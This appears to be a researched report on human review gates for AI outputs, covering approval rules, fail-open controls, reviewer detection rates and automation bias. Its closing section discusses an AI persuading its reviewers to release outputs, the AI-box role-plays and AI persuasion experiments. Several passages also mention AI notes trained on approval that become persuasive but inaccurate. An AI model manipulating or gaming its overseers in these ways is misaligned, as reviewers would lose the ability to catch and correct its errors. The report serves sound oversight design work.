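Here μ is how favourably people rate notes in general, i_u is how generously this user rates them, f_u · f_n is how well the note suits the user's viewpoint, and i_n is the note's helpfulness score. If only one political camp likes a note, the f_u · f_n term accounts for the good ratings, so i_n stays low and the note stays hidden. This rule could help with answers such as the pension strategy, where reviewers disagree about what would be harmful. It would be a poor way to check a methadone dose, because one specialist who spots an error should be able to stop the answer even if her colleagues disagree.

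The company also needs a rule for answers on which reviewers don't reach a verdict. On X, notes without a verdict stay hidden. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested one AI note writer and found that raters approved 13.07 per cent of its notes and rejected 1.12 per cent, which left nearly 86 per cent undecided. The approved notes waited a median of 7.38 hours. If X had released every note that wasn't rejected, all the undecided ones would have gone out without approval.

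A gate for potentially harmful answers should therefore hold anything that reviewers haven't approved. The delay may do harm, since the pharmacist's patient may be in pain. The company should at least tell the pharmacist immediately that it is holding the answer, so he can call a specialist instead.

### The decision and the record

The reviewer may correct an answer instead of rejecting it, for example by replacing the fixed ratio with a table. The corrected text is a new output, and someone else should review it before release. To enforce this, the company can attach each approval to a digest, a short code that software computes from the exact text. Changing a single digit of the dose changes the digest, so the old approval is no longer valid.

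The record should include the question, the answer, and each reviewer's first verdict, reasons and time spent. *Local AI pre-screening* proposes also keeping the full instructions to the model, its version and its settings. Without these, a journal might not notice that a supplier had changed the model between two reviews. A company with a review gate has the same problem, because good answers from last month's model are weak evidence that its replacement will answer well.

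### What gives a reviewer real power?

Sterz and colleagues give four conditions for effective oversight. The person must be able to change what happens, know enough about the situation, be in control of her own actions, and intend to reduce the risk. They treat competence as something that helps a person meet these conditions, not as a separate condition. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know how methadone differs from morphine can't tell when an answer about them should be rejected, even if she has the authority to reject it.

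Time affects several of these conditions. Six minutes may be enough to compare one ratio with a published table, but not to check how a patient's eight medicines interact. A reviewer with a quota of a hundred answers a day is also less free to hold one back than the written policy suggests. Her intentions matter too, and Sterz and colleagues warn against giving the same person conflicting roles, such as reviewing the answers and keeping the hospital as a customer.

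The ability to stop the release is the easiest to overlook, because a company can appear to have it when it doesn't. Jarmak built an approval queue for decisions that an AI agent was not allowed to make alone. An audit later found that some scripts carried on when a required component was missing, and that some commands could run without the check the queue was supposed to enforce. If a reviewer clicked "reject", the system would record the rejection, but the action could still go ahead because nothing connected the record to the program that carried out the action.

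Engineers say that such a control "fails open". A company can avoid this by making the delivery software refuse to send any answer without a valid approval, so that no answers go out if the review system breaks. Jarmak recommends testing a gate by causing the failures it is meant to handle, in a closed copy that can't reach real users. Testers could reject an answer and see whether it arrives anyway. They could also check whether an answer gets through when the database is disconnected, when the review deadline has passed, or when one word has been changed after approval. Jarmak's evidence on failing open is mostly personal experience and untested frameworks, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

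Reviewers without real power may also understand less of what they are reviewing. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation, and felt less connected to the crash, than those who had one. The experiment measured feelings rather than performance, but a reviewer who learns that her rejections have no effect has little reason to keep reading closely.

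### Could the AI ask for approval itself?

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) proposed a different arrangement, in which AI systems would be trained to ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing an employee. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, so the system might need to teach them the background and even quiz them.

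This would save a lot of reading, because people would see only the important decisions. The quiz also addresses a weakness of ordinary approval steps, which people can click through without understanding anything. But Schulman's proposal assumes a future in which AI systems mostly do what people intend. The AI system decides when to ask, so it won't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed. The system that gave the methadone ratio would probably have treated it as routine. An outside gate would send the answer to a specialist however the system had classified it.

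Schulman called his own idea "deeply flawed". He expected strong pressure to remove the approval step because it would slow things down. He was more worried that regulators would use it to protect jobs, and compared this with the conductors who still work on New York's subway because their union lobbied for them. Both objections also apply to review gates. A company could combine the two approaches by letting the system request extra review, as long as it can't use the same mechanism to avoid review.

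### Ten thousand answers a day

Suppose a company's system produces V = 10,000 answers a day, of which p = 0.5 per cent are bad. That makes 50 bad answers and 9,950 good ones. One reviewer reads each answer and stops d = 80 per cent of the bad ones, but also f = 5 per cent of the good ones (the false-hold rate). The daily results are:

- False releases: V × p × (1 − d) = 10
- False holds: V × (1 − p) × f ≈ 498

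The reviewers stop about 538 answers, of which only 40, or 7 per cent, are bad. Someone who takes a second look at the held answers will find that most are fine, and may come to expect the next one to be fine too. Most of the held answers are fine because the reviewers start with 9,950 good answers and only 50 bad ones, so even a small percentage of the good answers far outnumbers the bad ones.

Reading every answer once, at six minutes each, takes 1,000 reviewer hours a day. If a reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the company needs about 167 reviewers. A second review of every answer doubles the work, and its benefits depend on how the company combines the two verdicts. The table treats all reviewers as equally good and their mistakes as independent.

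| Rule | False releases a day | False holds a day | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 498 | 1,000 |
| Two reviewers, either can hold | 2 | 970 | 2,000 |
| Two reviewers, both must hold | 18 | 25 | 2,000 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 5 | 72 | 2,096 |

If an answer is stopped only when both reviewers hold it, more bad answers get through than with a single reviewer, for twice the work. Adding a third reviewer increases the work of two by less than 5 per cent, because she reads only the roughly 961 answers on which they disagree. Compared with letting either reviewer hold an answer, she releases about 900 more good answers a day and about three more bad ones. That trade is worthwhile for answers about train times but probably not for answers about methadone doses, so the company should choose a rule for each class of answer.

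### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The second reviewer in the table reduces false releases from 10 to 2 because she catches 80 per cent of what the first one missed. If she caught only 20 per cent, 8 would remain. This may happen even if she is as good as her colleague, since the answers he missed are likely to be the difficult ones.

Breast screening gives some idea of the size of this effect. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings in the Netherlands. The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers, who couldn't see the first readers' verdicts, found another 82. Doctors diagnosed 162 more before the women's next screening. The second readers caught 82 of the 244 cancers that the first had missed, or about a third. The first readers had caught 72 per cent of all these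 cancers, so equally good and fully independent second readers would have caught about 175 of the 244. Some of the 162 cancers may not have been visible at screening, in which case the second readers caught more than a third of the visible cancers that the first had missed. If second reviewers in the worked example caught a third of the errors that the first missed, between six and seven false releases a day would remain.

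The second readers added only 530 false alarms to the first readers' 2,312, whereas independent readers with the same false-alarm rate would have added about 2,260. People tend to suspect the same harmless images, just as they tend to miss the same cancers. A real second reviewer would therefore probably add less protection and fewer false holds than the table shows.

A formula from survey statistics expresses this as a number of independent opinions. If k reviewers have an average correlation ρ between their errors, together they are worth

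k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many reviewers the company hires. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged the same items with a correlation of 0.391, so they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation among ten AI judges, 0.206, which made them worth about 3.5. Using different families of models or different instructions did not remove the shared errors.

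These were AI judges, and the correlation between human reviewers may be higher or lower. But the formula suggests that a company should give its second reviewer a different task from the first reviewer's. For the methadone answer, one specialist could compare the ratio with published tables, and another could calculate doses for the most extreme patients. The calculation would expose the error even if the first reviewer's tables were out of date.

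### Auditing the released answers

The gate's records can't show how many bad answers got through, because the reviewers who released them thought they were good. To estimate that number, someone has to re-examine a random sample of released answers. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes an audit of this kind for a set of AI test cases. The researchers drew 400 cases at random from 6,913 that had already passed their checks. Three reviewers judged each case without seeing the expected result or each other's answers, then discussed their disagreements.

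The smaller the error rate a company wants to rule out, the larger its sample must be. As with rare side effects in drug trials, the chance of finding no bad answers among n answers is (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the share of answers that are bad. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) uses this formula to argue for asking a powerful AI system as few questions as possible. If one answer in 10,000 contains a disastrous error, a company that asks 1,000 questions has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. At 10,000 answers a day, its chance of getting through the first day without one would be only 37 per cent.

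To be 95 per cent confident that q is below a given limit, the company must find no bad answers in a sample whose size is about 3 divided by that limit. That means 3,000 answers for a limit of one in 1,000, and 30,000 for one in 10,000. Even if all 400 cases in the audit above had been correct, the audit would have ruled out only error rates above about 0.75 per cent.

A gate also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With two independent reviewers in the worked example, about one released answer in 4,500 is bad, yet a sample of 3,000 has only about a 50% chance of containing no bad answers. If auditors find one bad answer, they need to check about 4,750 answers in total, and find no more bad ones, to support the same limit.

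These figures assume that auditors notice every bad answer they read. If they catch 80 per cent, the sample needed for a rate of one in 1,000 rises to about 3,750 answers. But auditors read only answers that a reviewer has already passed, so they have to catch errors that someone else missed. If they catch 20 per cent of those, they need a sample of about 15,000. Repeating the original six-minute review is therefore an inefficient way to audit. Auditors should spend longer on each answer or use evidence that the reviewers didn't have, such as what happened to the patients.

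A random sample will also consist mostly of the most common requests, which may be for things like menu translations. Jarmak suggests sampling more heavily where the software is likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the real mix of cases. He also suggests checking a sample of the flagged cases to estimate how many are false alarms. To measure the detection rate directly, a company could slip known bad answers into the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers stop 80 out of 100, their true detection rate for answers of that kind is probably between 71 and 87 per cent.

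### Relaxing the gate

If the audits go well, the company may want to use one reviewer instead of two, or release some answers after only an automatic check. Jarmak recommends relaxing review for one class of action at a time, since hundreds of successful restarts of a computer service aren't evidence that an AI system can safely change passwords. Similarly, a good record on menu translations shouldn't affect how a company reviews drug doses.

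The amount of evidence matters as much as the success rate. Nine approvals out of ten and ninety out of a hundred are both 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent in the first case and from about 83 to 94 per cent in the second. Jarmak mentions a practitioner's suggestion to relax control once people approve 95 per cent of proposals without changes, and notes that no measurements support that figure. Jarmak advises deciding first how large an increase in failures would make relaxing control unacceptable, then working out how many cases it would take to detect that increase.

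Community Notes already relaxes its limits in this way. A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 notes, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of the company that operates the system. The writer's daily allowance then depends on its score, which is the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A score of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows the maximum of 500. The allowance can fall if the writer's notes get worse. Of 65 accounts that began the entry test, 32 went on to submit notes for rating.

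This scheme is weak because the raters' approval is the only evidence of quality. Li and colleagues warn that an AI system trained to win helpful ratings might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, and it would then earn a larger allowance. A company takes the same risk if it relaxes its gate because reviewers approve nearly everything, since the reviewers may have stopped checking the outputs. Later audits and harm reports are better evidence than approval rates. Jarmak similarly argues that a rising approval rate for software changes is a bad sign if engineers are also reversing more of the approved changes.

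For some classes, the company will never have enough evidence. If people ask for detailed laboratory procedures with dangerous viruses five times a week, collecting 3,000 answers to audit would take more than eleven years, and the company would probably replace the model many times before then. Even if all 3,000 answers were faultless, the true error rate could still be one in 1,000, which may be far too high when one error could start an epidemic. Jarmak would permanently require human approval for actions like these, however good the record.

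## How often do human reviewers catch bad AI outputs?

The reviewer in the worked example catches 80 per cent of bad answers, but the doctors in the experiment that most resembles a review gate caught only about a third. Detection rates vary widely between tasks, and people seem to do best when they can check the answer against something outside it.

### Doctors checking replies to patients

Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to messages that patients send their doctors online. A doctor reads each draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation of this process that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained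 errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed them. On average, the doctors missed the errors in 66.6 per cent of the flawed drafts. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, called the missed mistakes critical and added that doctors welcome such drafts as a way to save time.

If reviewers in the worked example caught only a third of the bad answers, about 33 of the 50 would reach users each day instead of 10. A second reviewer with the same detection rate would reduce this to about 22, if the two reviewers' misses were independent.

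Twenty doctors and four errors are a small basis for a general detection rate, and four different errors might have produced a very different rate. A detection rate means little without the false-hold rate, the share of good outputs that reviewers wrongly hold back. These doctors also had to answer a patient, so they had a reason to accept a usable draft. A reviewer whose only job is to decide whether an answer may go out might check more carefully.

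Doctors who are asked to look for errors find many. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians checked 100 cases against a detailed classification of errors and flagged at least one error in 57 of them. They found problems with clinical reasoning in 54 cases, but some of the errors concerned the clinic's workflow rather than the medicine, so the 57 replies were not necessarily all dangerous.

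In the clinics studied, staff used only a minority of the replies to patients that AI drafted for them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a New York City health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4 per cent of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80 per cent that nobody replied to, which gave the staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies, several of them with GPT-4, now an old model. In the real-world pilots it reviewed, clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them.

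Doctors' low use of the drafts is weak evidence that they checked them carefully. A doctor may discard a draft because it is too long, then send a shorter one that contains a wrong dose. The pilots recorded how often doctors used and changed the drafts, which is little help in estimating how many errors remained in what they sent.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports a large study of patient messages in which AI drafts contained errors and unnecessary details. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing such drafts than writing their own replies.

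Editing can also make a good answer worse. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye doctors to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly, or telling the AI what to change. Telling the AI what to change took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations, which a reviewer who has never worked in the clinic couldn't do.

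When reviewers can edit answers, even a low rate of new errors can cancel the benefit of review. In the worked example, reviewers who repaired a third of the 50 bad answers would correct about 17 a day. If they also introduced an equally serious error into more than 17 of the 9,950 good ones, or about one in 600, users would receive more bad answers than without review. A reviewer who can only release or hold an answer can't add errors to it.

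### Trusting wrong advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person fails to do something because the machine didn't prompt them. A reviewer who releases the fixed methadone ratio makes an error of commission. If the answer gave a correct dose but left out a warning about the patient's heart medicine, a reviewer who didn't notice would make an error of omission.

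The clearest measurement of the first kind comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers had made up but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

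| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a company that tested its reviewers only on correct outputs would have seen little reason to pay for experienced ones. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the images wrong.

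These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study that did include a no-advice comparison. The 223 healthcare professionals in the study diagnosed much more accurately with correct AI advice, but did significantly worse with incorrect advice than without any. Seeing a wrong answer may therefore make a person worse at judging the question.

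People also ignore correct AI outputs. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with 50 doctors, 26 of them senior and 24 still in training. Each had an hour for up to six written cases, with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, and therefore also did better than the doctors who used it.

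That trial used a model two years out of date, and newer ones probably do better alone. It also gave doctors a chatbot to consult, so its results don't distinguish doctors who rejected good advice from those who never asked for it. But if reviewers checking outputs before release held back every answer they disagreed with, and the system was more accurate than they were, most of the answers they held back would be correct.

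Ben Green surveyed oversight policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies assign to them. They rely on algorithms sometimes too much and sometimes too little, and they judge the accuracy of predictions badly. The legal scholar Laux, who cites Green's survey in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), adds that researchers still dispute the evidence for these biases.

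One recent field trial gives some support to the doubters. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers called compelling evidence that the doctors had not directly adopted the chatbot's text. That seems a fair conclusion about copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot's assessment had been wrong.

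The best result for human review comes from transcription. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. That is a reduction of nearly nine tenths, compared with the one third that Biro's doctors caught. A likely reason is that someone checking a transcript can compare it with a recording, or with her own memory of what she said, instead of having to judge it from the text alone.

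### Why do reviewers miss errors?

A person who sees an answer first tends to let it influence their own judgment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this anchoring and includes it among several biases that weaken oversight. The radiologists' results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. After ten correct suggestions in a row, a junior radiologist might reasonably decide that the machine was better than she was. Her mistake would be to infer too much from ten cases, since a system that is wrong a quarter of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of getting ten in a row right.

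Good writing makes errors harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Bowkis and colleagues and *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* both raise the concern that as AI systems improve, the errors that remain will mostly be hard to recognise. Reviewers would then catch a smaller share of errors even if they stayed just as careful. It is less certain that fluent text produces more automation bias than a bare number does. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but notes that the studies it covers didn't test it directly.

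People who review software use similar shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and who assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. The second assumption is unsafe, because AI-written code that passed automatic checks was often still unfit for use in an experiment cited by Relins and Birks (2026) in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about police use of AI.

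The experiments contain a far higher share of bad outputs than a working gate would. Biro's doctors met errors in 22 per cent of drafts, and the radiologists in 30 per cent of suggestions after the first ten. In the worked example, only 0.5 per cent of answers are bad, so a reviewer who reads 60 a day would meet a bad one about every three days and would have little reason to expect one in any particular answer. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, find that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the same holds for reading text, reviewers at a gate would probably catch a smaller share of errors than reviewers in these experiments did.

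People who have to approve too many requests can stop paying close attention to them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for a randomised trial of doctors using ChatGPT, suggests that long shifts may make uncritical acceptance more likely. Diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that someone else is answerable for the result, may have the same effect. This could happen when two reviewers check the same output and each relies on the other.

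Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine does more of a task, its operators get less practice, but they still have to handle the rare cases that it can't. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A pain specialist who spends five years approving an AI's answers about methadone, without treating any patients, may become worse at noticing a bad answer.

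The evidence that reviewers lose skill by relying on AI is weaker than the evidence for automation bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that only a few raised the loss of skill, and that researchers had not systematically followed clinicians over time to measure it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but this does not show that they miss more errors. The argument is strong enough to justify precautions that take little time, such as having reviewers answer some questions themselves each week.

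People may adapt to AI systems, as they learned which search results to trust. Mitchell and colleagues reply that authorising an AI agent's actions is harder than judging a web page, and that the systems are changing faster than people can learn about them. Their reply is weaker for a reviewer who checks outputs before release, since she often does judge something like a web page. But people who follow a bad search result usually find out, whereas a reviewer who releases a bad answer may never hear about it and so can't learn from the mistake.

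### Checking an analysis instead of a score

Most older research on automation bias concerns systems that give a number or a category. A police officer, for example, might see that a suspect scores 8 out of 10 for risk of reoffending. Relins and Birks argue that people can oversee such a tool because they do a different job from it. Researchers have measured how often the score is wrong. The officer doesn't have to check the calculation and instead adds information the tool lacks, such as the suspect's recent move to another city.

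A language model can instead write four pages about the suspect, drawing on dozens of reports. Relins and Birks point out that such an analysis may mislead even if every statement in it is true, because it can omit relevant evidence or give some evidence too much weight. No single error rate describes it, since there is no agreed standard for a correct analysis. It also reads like a colleague's work, so it doesn't look like something to evaluate. Any reasons the model gives for its conclusion may not help. Relins and Birks cite experiments in which models' explanations often failed to reflect what had determined their answers.

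They conclude that human review of such work is incoherent. To find an error, the officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out herself. If she can do that, she didn't need the machine; otherwise she can't verify what it wrote.

This argument wrongly assumes that checking an analysis always takes as much work as producing it. If the four pages state that the suspect threatened a neighbour in March, the officer can look up the March report in a minute or two, and she can check every important claim this way without repeating the whole analysis. But the argument is right about omissions. If the model left out a June report about a knife, she would have to read the whole file to discover that it was missing, because nothing in the four pages would lead her to it. *For the record* similarly reports that omissions in AI-written medical notes may be especially hard to identify,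 because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

A company that reviews outputs before release can reduce the problem by asking for outputs that are easier to check. It could require the system to link every claim to a page in the file and to list the reports it didn't use. A reviewer could then read the unused reports, or a random sample if there are too many. These steps still wouldn't show whether the analysis gives the right weight to what it includes, and two experienced officers might disagree about that.

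### Which countermeasures improve detection?

The best direct evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint about a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had training in AI. The doctors assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and for each case saw a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light. Each rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families.

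Doctors who had the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The trial combined several cues, so it doesn't show whether the accuracy figure, the rating or the light produced the benefit. A score for reasoning also can't be converted into a detection rate. Half of the recommendations were wrong, which gave the warnings many chances to help. At a gate where one answer in 200 is bad, most red lights might be false alarms. A green light on an error that all three models share could also make a reviewer less careful than no light at all.

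The obvious remedy for anchoring is to judge before seeing the AI's output, as the methadone reviewer did, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it too. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of this into a system and tested it in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more in collaborative arrangements than when doctors merely have access to them. But clinicians could get better at diagnosis without getting better at detecting AI errors. If such a system were used to vet AI outputs before release, the final synthesis would be another output to check, and it might lead a clinician to abandon a correct first judgment.

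Reviewers may also dislike judging first. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. If a company lets reviewers choose how they work, they may soon stop writing down their own answers before seeing the AI's.

**Planted errors**, the known bad answers that a company can use to measure detection, might also improve it. Mitchell and colleagues propose treating missed ones as a signal that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They present this as a design idea and report no trial of it. If a reviewer who reads 60 answers a day also gets three planted ones, the company will have 60 test results for her after 20 working days, enough to estimate a detection rate of one third to within about 12 percentage points.

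The planted answers would also raise the share of bad answers she sees from 0.5 to about 5 per cent, and would take 18 minutes a day. If people miss errors partly because errors are rare, the higher share might by itself make her more alert. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays for both purposes. The method could do harm if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, because reviewers would learn to look for the wrong things and the company would overestimate their skill.

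Another proposal is to ask reviewers for **written reasons**. Laux includes justification among six principles for designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers at important moments what would change their minds. Neither tests whether this improves detection. It probably depends on what the company accepts as a reason. A reviewer can write "looks fine" without checking anything, but "compared the ratio with the published table for high doses" describes a step that an auditor can repeat. The company should ask for reasons for releasing an output as well as for holding it, since reviewers in a hurry will otherwise choose whichever decision needs no writing.

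Asking the AI system for its reasons is a poor substitute for checking its output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that machine explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This may be because reviewers treat an explanation as evidence when it is only more text from the same source.

The evidence for **workload limits** is indirect. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* warns that having clinicians supervise AI drafts assumes they will catch every critical error, although reviewers do worse under real workflow pressure. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and an end to targets that reward volume, but don't measure how much any of these would help. They also suggest watching for reviewers who spend less and less time on each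 answer while approving the same share, which could be a sign of fatigue. This check becomes unreliable once reviewers know about it, because they can leave an answer open while they do something else.

Choosing better reviewers may matter more than any of these measures. The difference between the least and most experienced radiologists was 26 percentage points when the suggestions were wrong. Experience wasn't assigned at random, so hiring more experienced reviewers would not necessarily produce the same gain. The nudges in the trial with ChatGPT-5.1 are cheaper to introduce, and a company could use both.

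### Answers beyond the reviewer's expertise

A researcher has to know the right answer to plant an error, so these experiments measure how well people detect errors that some expert could already recognise. They can't measure how often reviewers would catch errors in a new drug mechanism that no pharmacologist understands, or in a proof that uses ideas unknown to the mathematicians checking it.

The limited evidence suggests that reviewers would do worse on answers that no expert could check. Inexperienced radiologists accepted more wrong suggestions than experienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check independently. But we can't assume that this trend continues when no expert can check the output. Reviewers who know that they can't judge the answers might defer to the system entirely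 or hold back every output, and the experiments don't show which is more likely.

Researchers can approximate human review of an AI that knows more than its reviewers by testing people who know less than the experimenters do. For example, they could give general practitioners a set of AI answers about rare cancers and have cancer specialists mark the results. By varying how much the reviewers know, they could measure how quickly error detection falls as the knowledge gap grows. They could also test whether planted errors, written reasons or a warning light still help when the reviewer doesn't understand the subject. For a company with a very capable AI system, this would be more informative than another study of experts checking routine work, but it would still need specialists who know the answers.

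## Can an AI influence the people who vet it?

The experiments with doctors and radiologists measured how often people miss errors that nobody had designed to fool them. An AI system's errors may be much harder for its reviewers to catch. The system may have an aim of its own and write whatever will persuade a reviewer to release the answer. Or its developers may have trained it on reviewers' approval, which makes answers that look right more common even if the system has no aims.

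### The AI-box role-plays

The best-known argument that an AI could talk its way past any human rests on two role-plays that Yudkowsky ran in 2002. People had told him that an AI in sealed hardware would be safe, because whoever talked to it could always refuse to let it out. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours while a doubter played the gatekeeper. He promised to pay $10 if he failed to persuade Nathan Russell in March and $20 if he failed with David McFadzean in July, but both men let him out.

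In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list reply, Yudkowsky (2002) refused to publish the conversations. He expected readers to say that they wouldn't have been convinced, and thought they would find this harder to believe without knowing what had happened. He may be right about the readers, but the secrecy also stops anyone from judging whether his arguments would work on a trained reviewer. The gatekeepers might have given in for some other reason, such as wanting people to take the danger seriously.

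Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". *AI-Box Experiment*, a short web history, lists five games, of which the AI player won three. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

The rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game also put the gatekeeper in a weaker position than a reviewer of AI outputs. The gatekeeper decides alone, has to keep talking and may not consult real friends. The AI player makes up the result of every test the gatekeeper runs, such as trying out a cancer cure or inspecting the AI's code. A reviewer of an answer about methadone can consult published tables, has a colleague who judges the answer separately, and is allowed to stop reading.

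In another respect, the rules are too lenient toward the gatekeeper, because the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately lets the AI go. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a later game against a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, checking with colleagues and declaring tests illegal. The AI player lost after 2 hours and 20 minutes, but by then the gatekeeper had granted access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and to live video from people's phones, and had agreed to a release of nanobots. At a review gate, each of these would probably count as a false release.

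### How persuasive is AI?

Much better evidence comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which AI systems competed with human persuaders over 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

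The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with an unrelated chat |
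|---|---|
| Randomly recruited lay people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top lay people from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

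Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to suspect their partner of making things up (correlation 0.05).

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

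### Would it work on a reviewer?

In these studies, the AI competed against canvassers and champion debaters to persuade paid participants in online surveys. The results don't show that it can persuade the debaters themselves. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, so the results show what it can do on request but not what it does while answering a question about methadone.

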